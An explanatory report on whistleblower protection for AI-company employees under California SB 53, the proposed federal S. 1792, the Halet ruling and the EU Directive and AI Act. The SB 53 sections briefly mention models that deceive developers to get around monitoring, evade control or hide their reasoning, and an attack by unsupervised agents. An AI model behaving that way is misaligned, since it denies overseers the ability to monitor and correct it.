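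Famous cases can also distort the rate of retaliation, because a dismissal makes a better story. Griffith University reported that in a large survey of Australian public employees, only 22 per cent of whistleblowers said that managers or colleagues had treated them badly. According to IBAC, an anti-corruption agency in the state of Victoria, a later study put that figure at 41 per cent, but found that 81 per cent had experienced some negative repercussion. The rate depends on what the researchers count. Workplace surveys can also miss people who have already lost their jobs.

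Thirty cases would be too few for a precise figure even without these problems. If a random sample of 30 whistleblowers included 17 who had suffered retaliation, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 73 per cent.

### The people these collections leave out

Most employees who raise a concern never go outside their organisation, according to Public Concern at Work's British study *Whistleblowing the inside story*. Collections of famous cases leave out the problems that managers fix, which makes internal channels look worse than they are.

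Many others say nothing. The New Zealand Ombudsman reported a survey in which 24 per cent of people had witnessed serious wrongdoing at work, but only 37 per cent of those had made a protected disclosure. Beri and Baker recorded what deterred their whistleblowers, such as fear of retaliation, but all 30 spoke up anyway. To learn what keeps people quiet, a researcher would have to compare whistleblowers with colleagues who knew the same facts and stayed silent. Beri and Baker collected some information about such colleagues, but it was too patchy to release.

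Mistaken accusers are missing as well. The employee whose false suspicions led to seven dismissals at the Canadian health ministry would be unlikely to appear on a list of notable whistleblowers. Beri and Baker do address the worry that rewards would encourage false reports, arguing that the number of such reports matters little as long as the office rarely acts on them. This is a good argument about whether companies will obey the law, but it leaves out the person under suspicion, who may spend a year under investigation before the office clears them.

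Researchers seldom study harm to anyone except the whistleblower. *What Happens After Whistleblowing?* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies of what follows a disclosure. Thirty-one looked only at the whistleblower's side, two at the alleged wrongdoers' side, and one at the side of other people, such as colleagues. The reviewers warn that policies built on this research may disregard the rights of the accused. The data fields Beri and Baker describe also leave out what happened to other people named in a disclosure.

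AIWI's account of Krupski's case, for example, lists what he suffered and what regulators did afterwards, but doesn't mention the people whose data was leaked. Krupski gave *Handelsblatt* 100 gigabytes of Tesla's records, according to Silicon UK's *Tesla Whistleblower Wins Free-Speech Award*. Tesla said two former employees had leaked data to the paper, and Axios' *Tesla says insiders leaked employees' data* (2023) reports that this data included home addresses and Social Security numbers. WSVN's *Tesla begins notifying workers who were affected by data breach* reports that 75,735 people were affected.

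One of Krupski's complaints was that a service engineer could see the personal data, so he had a reason to be interested in it. But he could have proved the complaint with a handful of records, with the names covered. AIWI could add to each case study how many people the material identified and what is known to have happened to them. What happened to them would count in Krupski's favour, because *Handelsblatt* told Tesla that it would not publish the data, and Tesla said it had detected no misuse.

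## US law and AI employees: California's SB 53 and the federal bill

Krupski won his cases in Norway, but an American in his position would first have to work out which law applied, because the United States has no single law that protects whistleblowers. Congress has tended to write protections for one industry at a time, usually after a disaster. Enron's collapse led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that lawmakers should not wait for a disaster this time, because they already know how AI companies keep insiders quiet. California passed a law for frontier developers, SB 53, in September 2025. A federal bill introduced in May 2025 would go further in most respects.

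### Laws written for other purposes

Sarbanes-Oxley forbids listed companies from punishing employees who report fraud against shareholders. Dodd-Frank added awards for people who report to the SEC, which had paid out more than $2.2 billion by mid-2025, according to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). The SEC's ban on impeding reports covers threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It applies to private companies as well as listed ones, but it protects only communication with the SEC about possible violations of securities law. An employee of an AI company who was worried about a dangerous model would have to show that the company had misled investors about it, much as Haugen's lawyers did with harm to teenagers.

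California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, is more useful. It covers employees in every industry who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of law. They can report to a government agency, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that the statute does not cover contractors, whom frontier developers often hire to test their models for dangerous behaviour.

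Federal trade-secret law also protects whistleblowers. Since 2016, anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer has been immune from trade-secret liability if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or third-party evaluators.

Each of these protections depends on at least a suspected violation. Bullock and Arnold give an example in which such protections may help little. A company's tests show that users can trick its model into carrying out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company adds safeguards that its employees think anyone could get around, misrepresents the test results in public, and releases the model. An employee then tells a government agency in confidence. When Bullock and Arnold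 wrote this in June 2025, it was doubtful whether the employee would have had any legal remedy if fired, because it was unclear whether the company had broken a law.

A few laws protect people who report dangers that break no law. They cover federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and railroad workers who report hazardous conditions. New York also protects private employees who report such dangers, but most frontier developers are based in California.

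### Who and what SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It puts extra duties on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI counted only two companies publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. The list is probably longer now.

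California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports a violation of law, including a violation of SB 53. SB 53 also protects reports of dangers that involve no violation, but only when they come from a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a loss of control of a model that injures someone and a theft of model weights that causes injury or loss of property.

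It is unclear how many people this includes. LawAI notes that a broad reading could cover everyone who works on information security, since they help prevent the theft of weights, while a narrow one might cover only part of the safety team. Employees will not know which reading a court prefers until after they have spoken out. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry wanted.

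The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
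- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This is a very high bar. A model that seemed likely to kill 50 people would not meet it, nor would one that seemed likely to kill hundreds in separate incidents. The definition also specifies how large the harm must be but not how probable, so it does not help an employee who cannot estimate the chance of a disaster.

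In Bullock and Arnold's example, the cyberattacks would probably not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53 unless the loss of infrastructure also killed or injured many people, because a human would be directing them and the expected damage is far below $1 billion. But a large developer must follow its own published safety framework and must not make materially false statements about doing so. If the misrepresented tests were part of that framework, an employee could safely report the lie but, oddly, might have no protection for reporting only the danger.

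The same problem arises with the internal warnings that reportedly preceded the Hugging Face break-in. Sayidali and colleagues think it unclear whether the law would have protected someone who took such a warning to the government. SB 53 covers this kind of event, an attack by unsupervised agents, but an employee could hardly have predicted that it would cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

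SB 53 works better for reporting violations, some of which are surprisingly minor. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These incidents can include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The insiders who told Axios in November that advanced models were hiding their reasoning may have been describing such incidents. If so, an employee with reasonable cause to believe that their company had missed the 15-day deadline could report it to the state without having to prove that anyone was harmed.

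### Recipients, the internal channel and remedies

A covered employee can report a catastrophic risk to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The law does not define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. Excluding them would be strange, since Haugen and the later Meta whistleblowers took much of their evidence to Congress.

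Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must send the employee who made the report a monthly update on its investigation. It must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, which should make it harder for managers to hide a complaint. The company doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it, but the law doesn't forbid sharing it with them. Quarterly briefings are too slow to help an employee who is worried about a launch next week.

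An employee may use the internal channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 forbids retaliation only if they had reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore follow the company's procedure exactly, lose their anonymity, and be fired with no claim under SB 53. LawAI adds that companies can probably work out who sent many of the reports and that nothing explicitly bars them from trying. The simplest solution would be to protect every good-faith report made through the internal channel, since these reports do not reveal secrets outside the company.

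An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, recover legal fees if they win, and ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues. The court must consider how the company's conduct might frighten other employees, and the order stays in force during an appeal. The state can also fine the company up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for a large developer that fails to report an incident. The threat of a lawsuit probably deters companies more than the fine does, but it depends on an employee being willing to sue.

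Companies must tell covered employees about these rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by writing to them every year. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticises the law but credits it for this. The requirement matters because many of the AI insiders surveyed earlier did not know where to turn.

Starting in 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual report on the disclosures the office has reviewed, which should provide the first official figures on how employees are using the law. A count of disclosures will not show how many people lost their jobs for making them, so the state should also publish the number of retaliation claims.

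### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The main federal proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, or S. 1792, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would cover employees and independent contractors, including former ones, whatever their job. They could report two kinds of problem:

1. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.
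2. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means.

The person only needs to reasonably believe that the problem exists. They could report it to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, their supervisor, or someone else working for the company who they reasonably believe can investigate it.

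The second definition fits Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about security at OpenAI. In 2024 California law would have helped him only if the weak security was illegal. Under the bill, a reasonable belief that someone could steal the company's technology would have been enough. However, OpenAI might have disputed whether the board members who received the memo were "working for" the company.

The federal bill's "substantial and specific" standard is much easier to meet than SB 53's "catastrophic risk". According to Sayidali and colleagues, federal whistleblower law has used the phrase for decades, and courts have not required a potential catastrophe. But Bullock and Arnold think the standard would probably not protect someone who reported highly speculative fears about the future, and many of AI safety researchers' worries are of that kind. Bok would approve of this limit, but a confidential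 warning to a regulator accuses nobody in public, so there is less reason to require that the danger be close.

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury trial. An employee who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Someone who earned $400,000 a year and was out of work for two years would receive $1.6 million plus interest for lost pay.

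No contract could remove the bill's rights, and a company could not make an employee go through arbitration first. Arbitration sends a dispute to a private decision-maker instead of a court, often in secret, so it can hide a pattern of retaliation from other employees. But the ban on waivers would protect only the rights in the bill. A company could still ask departing staff to promise not to criticise it in a newspaper, and might be able to sue them if they broke that promise. The bill would therefore have overridden only part of OpenAI's old exit agreements.

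### Where the bill stands

The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 organisations wrote to its chairman in support. A Republican and a Democrat introduced a companion bill in the House. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes in some form. Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August that the amendment was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They also mention the draft Great American AI Act, which has its own whistleblower protections.

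Sayidali and colleagues call S. 1792 the strongest of these proposals but say it leaves three significant gaps, which Congress could close with tools from other federal whistleblower laws. They have an interest in the subject, since Koch founded AIWI. They praise the defence amendment for adding contractors, although the original bill already covers independent contractors.

The federal bill offers whistleblowers no awards and does not require companies to set up an anonymous channel. More seriously, it gives no agency the job of investigating a dangerous model. The SEC has staff who can follow up a tip about fraud, but someone who reported that a model could help make a weapon might reach an official with neither the expertise nor the power to act. California has a similar problem, because its Attorney General has no clear mandate to act when a company has broken no law. An office like the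 one Beri and Baker propose would help more than further improvements to the rules on retaliation.

Federal legislation could also weaken California's law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress removed the duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents, a Californian employee could no longer report breaches of them, even if the ban on retaliation survived.

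### One disclosure, four recipients

The earlier example of the skipped weapons test assumed that no law made the company's promise binding. Suppose instead that the company is a large frontier developer in California and promised the test in its published framework. Skipping the test then breaks SB 53. An employee on the safety team has the email in which an executive ordered that the test be skipped.

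| Who receives the report? | Does California law forbid retaliation? | Would S. 1792 forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's manager | Yes | Only if the employee reasonably believes the company is ignoring a substantial and specific danger |
| California's Attorney General | Yes | On the same condition |
| A third-party evaluator | No | Probably not |
| A newspaper | No | No |

In this case the federal bill would protect the employee less than the state law. Its definition of a violation covers only federal law, so a breach of SB 53 would not count by itself. The employee would have to show a danger, and because nobody tested the model, nobody knows whether it is dangerous. Congress could fix this by adding violations of state AI laws to the definition.

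The company might answer that it had changed its framework and still had three weeks left to publish the change. Even if that defeated the accusation, the employee's claim could still succeed, because California protects employees who make a reasonable mistake.

Suppose instead that the company ran the test, found that the model gave expert help with a biological weapon, disclosed this honestly, and released the model in a way that its framework allowed. There would be no violation, but the safety employee could still report a catastrophic risk to their manager or the Attorney General. A colleague in payroll who read the same result would probably have no protection under California law. The federal bill would protect both employees.

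Evaluators are the most surprising omission from the protected recipients, because an evaluator may be the only recipient who can understand the test results, and the company may already have given it access to the model. S. 1792 might help if the company had hired the evaluator to investigate, since the evaluator's staff could then count as people working for the company. The wording covers an evaluator that took no money from the company less clearly, so the bill might give employees less protection for speaking to a more independent evaluator. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October is one reason to settle the question. A law could protect reports to any evaluator that already had access to the relevant system under a duty of confidentiality.

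Evaluators have little protection. SB 53 does not forbid a developer to cut off an evaluator that tells the state about a danger. S. 1792 would cover an individual contractor paid by the developer, but probably not someone employed and paid by a separate evaluation organisation.

SB 53's omission of disclosures to the press is easier to defend, because nobody can withdraw a published secret. But LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent. If a manager and the Attorney General both ignored an employee's warning about a clear threat to life, the employee would have to risk their job to warn anyone else. A narrow exception for that situation, limited to the facts people need to protect themselves, would be reasonable.

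### Why retaliation is hard to prove

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive a few weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and no public evidence establishes who is right.

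A dismissal soon after an employee raises safety concerns doesn't by itself prove retaliation, though the timing is usually what people notice first. Suppose 100 senior employees raise safety concerns, and their companies would have dismissed two of them within two months anyway. If the companies also dismiss three others for speaking up, five people lose their jobs soon afterwards, and the dates alone can't show which three were dismissed in retaliation.

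OpenAI has most of the better evidence. It would help to know whether the discrimination allegation came before or after the executive's objections, whether the people who dismissed her knew about those objections, and how OpenAI had treated others accused of similar conduct, but outsiders can't see any of this. The company may have a decent reason to withhold it, because the male employee has a claim to privacy whether or not the allegation is true.

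Both explanations can also be partly correct. A manager might receive a genuine complaint about an employee, investigate it properly, and then choose dismissal over a warning because the employee had become a nuisance.

SB 53 deals with this by dividing the burden of proof. The employee must first show that their report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the decision, though not necessarily the main one. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report. S. 1792 would use a similar rule from aviation law. In the example of the nuisance, the company would lose if it normally gave people a warning for the same misconduct.

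This rule is sensible because the company has the records, but it also burdens honest employers. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could file a safety report first, and the company would then need strong evidence to dismiss them. Good records would usually provide that evidence, and SB 53 expressly allows discipline for unrelated conduct while a temporary court order is in force.

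None of this helps the executive unless the law protected her original report. Her concerns were apparently about a product's effect on children, which is far from a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Unless she had reasonable cause to believe the launch was illegal, California's whistleblower laws might not protect her even if she could prove OpenAI dismissed her for objecting. S. 1792 would give her a better argument, since a danger to children can be substantial and specific even if it wouldn't kill 50 people.

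### Trade secrets

Employers worry that broad protection would let employees take whatever they liked. Bullock and Arnold accept that a carelessly written law might let disgruntled staff give important technical secrets to competitors and escape punishment. A few pages on a frontier developer's training method could be worth a great deal of money.

The usual reply is that these laws limit who may receive the secret. Neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 protects a disclosure to a competitor, so neither would have protected Linwei Ding, who wanted Google's files for a startup. Officials who receive a trade secret do not normally use it to compete with the developer. California also exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law, so a competitor could not use that law to get a copy. The state also directs officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets before passing a report to another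 part of government.

I find this reply mostly convincing for reports to officials, though officials can leak too, and a company cannot check how well an agency guards its files. The reply does not justify broad protection for giving technical files to the press.

S. 1792 may protect trade secrets too well in one respect. It covers only a "lawful act" by the employee and contains no trade-secret immunity, while the existing federal immunity applies only to reports of suspected violations of law. If an employee gave a regulator confidential test results about a serious but legal danger, the company could argue that the disclosure was trade-secret theft and therefore not a lawful act protected by the bill. A court might well reject this argument, but the legal threat could keep employees quiet. Congress should extend the immunity to every confidential report that the bill is meant to protect.

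### Federal contractors

Employees of AI companies that sell to the government may have another source of protection. Federal law forbids many contractors to punish staff for telling management or certain officials about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A court might still ask how closely the danger was connected with the government contract.

Congress is close to strengthening these rules. The Senate passed the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act in May 2026, and the House passed its own version in July. The House version left out contractors for the intelligence agencies, according to FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*. On 30 November the House debated an amended version of the Senate's bill. Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026) reports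 that the amended bill won a voice vote, but the member in charge of it then objected that too few members were present, which postponed the final vote. If the House passes it, the Senate will have to agree to the changes.

The bill would protect contractors' staff even when a federal official had ordered the retaliation. This could matter for AI, because a government department embarrassed by a report about a model it used might pressure the developer to get rid of the employee who made the report. The bill leaves out intelligence contractors, which would be a serious gap if more AI research became classified, since the Espionage Act would also prevent those employees from going to the press.

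### What the laws do for named employees

SB 53 and the federal bill focus mainly on whistleblowers and the companies that might punish them, and much less on the other people who appear in disclosed documents.

SB 53 partly keeps the names of people mentioned in a report out of public view. The whole report, names included, is exempt from the public records law, and the Attorney General's annual summary must be anonymous. But the Attorney General may send the original report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The officials who decide whether to send it must consider trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The list does not include the privacy of a junior engineer whose name appears in an email, and the law does not require anyone to remove that name before passing the report on.

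Named employees also have no right under SB 53 to hear an accusation against them or reply to it. Investigators have a good reason not to alert them at once, since an executive who learned of a report might destroy evidence or look for its source. That reason weakens once the evidence is secure, and investigators should then hear the employee's side before reaching a conclusion.

S. 1792 would require the Department of Labor to notify everyone named in a retaliation complaint. The requirement doesn't cover other complaints, so an engineer accused of hiding a failed test might not learn of the accusation. The bill counts individual officers and employees as employers only if they pay the whistleblower. Most managers do not personally pay their staff, so the company, rather than the manager, would probably be liable for a manager's retaliation.

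California's general statute protects employees whom an employer wrongly believes to have reported a violation. SB 53's own ban covers only people who actually made a disclosure, and S. 1792 likewise protects people only for what they did. If a company mistakenly dismissed a safety researcher over a colleague's report about a danger that broke no law, the researcher might have less protection than the colleague.

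## European law: a court's balancing test and the AI Act's reporting rules

European law gives people named in a report more rights than SB 53 or S. 1792 does, and it sometimes protects a source who goes to the press. Some of these protections come from the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, including Britain. The rest come from the EU, whose Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law. Since August 2026, the directive has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

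### What Raphaël Halet gave a journalist

The leading case under the Convention is the European Court of Human Rights' *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). Raphaël Halet worked in Luxembourg for the accounting firm PwC, which negotiated the tax treatment of multinational companies with the tax authority. The resulting agreements were legal and let the companies pay far less than the normal rate.

In 2010 an auditor, called A.D. in the judgment, copied 45,000 pages of PwC's documents and later passed them to a television journalist. Halet contacted the journalist in May 2012, ten days after the first programme. Later that year he handed over 16 more documents, including 14 tax returns, which he had chosen because the companies were well known. A second programme used some of them. Halet later pointed out that one group's annual general meetings in Luxembourg had lasted one minute on average, according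 to the papers attached to its returns.

PwC dismissed Halet in December 2014. A criminal court convicted both men of theft, breach of professional secrecy and other offences. It gave Halet a nine-month suspended prison sentence and a €1,000 fine. The appeal judges dropped the prison sentence but kept the fine. They accepted that his documents were genuine, that he had acted in good faith and that only the media could have raised the alarm. But they thought the tax returns added nothing "essential, new and previously unknown" to the debate, and that the harm to PwC outweighed their value. The Luxembourg courts eventually acquitted A.D. over the documents he had given the journalist.

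They therefore excused a leak of tens of thousands of pages because it had started the public debate, but punished a later leak of 16 documents. A rule that protects only the first source would discourage other insiders from confirming what that source said, and anonymous warnings about AI companies badly need such confirmation.

In 2021 a seven-judge chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found that Luxembourg had not violated Halet's right to free expression. In February 2023 the court's Grand Chamber found, by 12 votes to 5, that Luxembourg had violated it. The Grand Chamber awarded him €15,000, plus €40,000 for legal costs.

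### The six criteria

The court took its criteria from *Guja v. Moldova*, a 2008 case about an official in Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office who lost his job for giving the press evidence of apparent government interference in criminal justice. The court ruled in his favour. The criteria resemble the conditions that De George and Delmas propose. The court does not rank them and decides only after considering them all together.

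| Criterion | What the court considers | How it applied to Halet |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Whether the source could have gone to a superior or an authority before the media | Telling his superiors would have been useless, because the tax arrangements were legal and were PwC's normal business |
| Authenticity | Whether the source checked the information as far as possible | Nobody disputed that the documents were genuine |
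| Good faith | Whether the source wanted personal gain or had a grudge | He acted neither for profit nor to harm PwC |
| Public interest | Whether the information matters to the public or only satisfies its curiosity | High, even though the debate had already begun |
| Harm | The damage to the employer and everyone else | Real, but smaller than the public interest |
| Penalty | How severe it is, and whether it would deter other sources | A criminal conviction on top of a dismissal was disproportionate |

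The finding on channels could help AI employees in Europe. The people who disclosed OpenAI's shortened safety tests described a practice that managers presumably knew about and had approved. Under *Halet*, a source may be able to report such a practice, if lawful, directly to someone outside the company. An employee who found that one executive had secretly broken company policy would have a weaker excuse for not going to the board first, because the board might well fix the problem.

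The authenticity criterion protects people from careless accusations. In *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021), a hospital had dismissed a doctor who had lodged a criminal complaint accusing a colleague of active euthanasia. The accusation was unfounded, and although the doctor had made it in good faith, he had not checked it as well as he could have. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation of his rights, according to its case-law summary *Article 10 Whistle-blowing*.

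The good-faith criterion is harder to defend because many of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study had a grudge. The *Halet* judgment itself quotes a United Nations expert who thinks a source's motives should not matter if the source believed the information was true.

### Public interest against harm

The judgment sorts information into three groups, starting with the one in which the public interest is normally strongest:

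1. unlawful acts;
2. acts that are lawful but reprehensible; and
3. matters that start a public controversy about whether they harm the public interest.

Much of what AI insiders disclose would fall into the second or third group. Cutting safety tests to a few days might count as reprehensible. A disclosure that a company has a far stronger model than any it has released would probably belong in the third. The court described that group mainly in terms of public authorities, but accepted that information about private companies can also be in the public interest.

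The Grand Chamber thought that Luxembourg's judges had taken too narrow a view of the public interest. It reasoned that a debate can continue for years and draw on new information, and that someone may have to raise the alarm several times before anybody acts. The Luxembourg judges had criticized Halet for choosing famous companies' tax returns. The Grand Chamber saw this choice as an advantage, because ordinary taxpayers know these companies and can understand a tax return much more easily than a complex corporate structure. It also took into account the public interest in other countries, such as France, that might have lost tax revenue.

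In weighing the harm caused by the leak, the Luxembourg judges had considered only the harm to PwC. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the leak had damaged the firm's reputation, particularly with clients who relied on it to keep their affairs confidential. But it found no lasting damage, and according to press reports, PwC's turnover and workforce had grown after one difficult year. The court also considered the damage to the clients' own reputations and the public interest in preventing theft and protecting professional secrecy. It concluded that the value of the disclosure outweighed all of these concerns.

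The conclusion seems right. The clients were large companies, and any damage to their reputations came from accurate information about their own tax affairs. But the court said little about how serious each harm was, so the judgment is a poor guide to cases where the third parties are private individuals. If Halet's documents had included a junior clerk's medical records, judges would now have to count the harm to the clerk, even if PwC had lost nothing. They would presumably also consider whether Halet could have left the records out.

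### The dissent

Four of the five dissenting judges wrote a joint opinion. They mainly objected to the new third group of information, which they called too vague. Almost anything could start a debate, they argued, including a leader's health or a politician's bank balance. They wanted to keep the distinction between a journalist who publishes a secret and a doctor or bank employee who has a professional duty to keep it. They also thought the third group was unnecessary because Halet's documents belonged in the second. The fifth dissenter, Judge Kjølbro, also rejected the third group.

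The four judges made other objections:

- The Luxembourg judges had applied the *Guja* criteria faithfully, and the Grand Chamber then faulted them under criteria it had just changed.
- It was surprising to add so many harms to one side of the balance and still find that the other side weighed more.
- Halet wanted to take part in the revelations but had little to offer.
- A fine of €1,000 was mild, and the dismissal was more like a divorce by mutual consent.

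The complaint about vagueness is a good one, because sources need to know in advance whether the law will protect them. Halet gave the documents to the journalist in 2012 and won his case in 2023, and two panels of the same court reached opposite conclusions. An employee with a week to decide could not have predicted the outcome. The objection about the dismissal is much weaker. PwC had required Halet to accept a mortgage of €10 million on his assets as part of a settlement, which suggests that the parting was not amicable.

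### The Whistleblower Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) is more predictable. It sets minimum standards that member states had to write into their own laws by December 2021. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants and former staff, a much wider group than SB 53 protects for reporting dangers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation.

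The source must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach of EU law in one of the areas the Directive covers. A breach includes lawful conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. Suppose a company had to test a model for dangerous abilities and deliberately chose questions too easy to reveal any. An employee could report this even if the company had technically obeyed the rule.

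Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months of acknowledging it, tell the source what they are doing about it. Member states should encourage people to report internally first, but a source may go directly to a public authority. The authority has three months to respond, or six in justified cases.

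The Directive protects someone who goes public only if:

- they have already reported to an authority, whether or not they tried the company first, and nobody took appropriate action in time;
- they reasonably believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage; or
- they reasonably believe that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for example because the authority is involved in the breach.

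National laws that protect sources who speak to the press continue to apply separately.

An employee who reported first to the company and then to an authority might have to wait more than six months before going public, or more than nine if the authority needed extra time. By then the company might have replaced the model that worried the employee. The exception for irreversible damage is therefore important, but it would be hard to use if nobody had tested the model and the employee could not show that it was dangerous.

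If the Directive had applied in 2012, Halet could not have relied on the first condition, because he went straight to a journalist. He might have argued that complaining to the tax authority about PwC's tax arrangements was pointless because the authority had approved them.

A source who meets the Directive's conditions does not break a confidentiality agreement or trade-secret law by disclosing information they reasonably thought necessary to reveal the breach. Because of this necessity condition, the Directive may not protect someone who publishes an entire mailbox when one email proves the breach. The Directive also does not excuse a separate crime the source committed to get the information, such as hacking. Authorities that receive trade secrets may use them only to follow up the report.

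No contract can remove these rights. If a source shows that they made a report and then suffered a detriment, the court must presume that the employer retaliated unless the employer proves it had good reasons. This is more generous to sources than California's rule, under which employees must first show that their report probably contributed to the employer's decision.

### Confidentiality for the source and the accused

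Only the staff who handle a report may know who made it, unless the source explicitly agrees. The same rule covers any detail that someone could use to work out the source's identity, so it guards against jigsaw identification. Disclosing a description of the source's job, like those in the Meta whistleblowers' published declarations, could break the rule even without a name.

The law may require authorities to reveal a source's identity during an investigation or trial, partly so that the accused can defend themselves. The authorities must normally warn the source first and explain why in writing. Member states decide whether companies and authorities have to accept anonymous reports, but anonymous sources keep their protection if someone later identifies them.

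The accused must be presumed innocent, and have the right to be heard and to see their file. The right to be heard would have helped the people whom the Canadian health ministry wrongly fired. Authorities must keep the identity of the accused confidential during an investigation. Member states must penalise sources who knowingly make false reports and provide for compensation.

These rights can conflict with the source's. Suppose an accused manager finds in the file an account of a meeting that only the manager and two other people attended. The manager then has just two suspects. Investigators could reduce the risk of exposing the source by obtaining the minutes and relying on those instead.

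The European Union's definition of the accused includes anyone the report associates with the breach. A project manager who carried out an executive's emailed order to cancel a test would probably qualify, but an engineer who was only copied on the email would not. The company's reporting channel must protect the engineer's identity, and anyone handling the report must delete personal data that is clearly irrelevant to it. But the engineer has no right to be heard, which could matter if readers of the email drew the wrong conclusion about the engineer.

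These rules do little to protect employees once a newspaper has named them. The Directive does not require journalists to protect anyone's identity. It obliges member states to punish people who reveal a source's identity, but not people who reveal an accused person's. An employee's best protection may be the rule that a source can disclose only what seems necessary. If a source published an employee's name when it was irrelevant, the Directive would not stop the employee from using ordinary privacy law against the source.

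### Breaches of the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, applies the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. This protection began on 2 August 2026. Before then, according to the law firm Kinstellar, people who reported problems with AI were protected only if the problem fell in an area the Directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

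The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, had opened its reporting tool the previous November. For more than eight months, employees could use it to report breaches of the AI Act without any guarantee that the Directive would protect them. The Commission was open about this, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025) reported.

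The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is for people with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models, or to a provider of other AI systems that the AI Office supervises. They can write in any EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. A secure inbox lets them follow the progress of their report and lets the office ask for details that investigators need, which anonymous tips often leave out. The deadlines for responding range from seven working days to six months (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Members of the public have a separate complaints tool, which is not anonymous.

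The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, left the start date of whistleblower protection unchanged but postponed the rules for many high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until December 2027. Until then, an employee who finds that a hiring system would break those rules may have no breach of the Act to report. But Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the changes, so more people may now be able to use the office's whistleblower tool.

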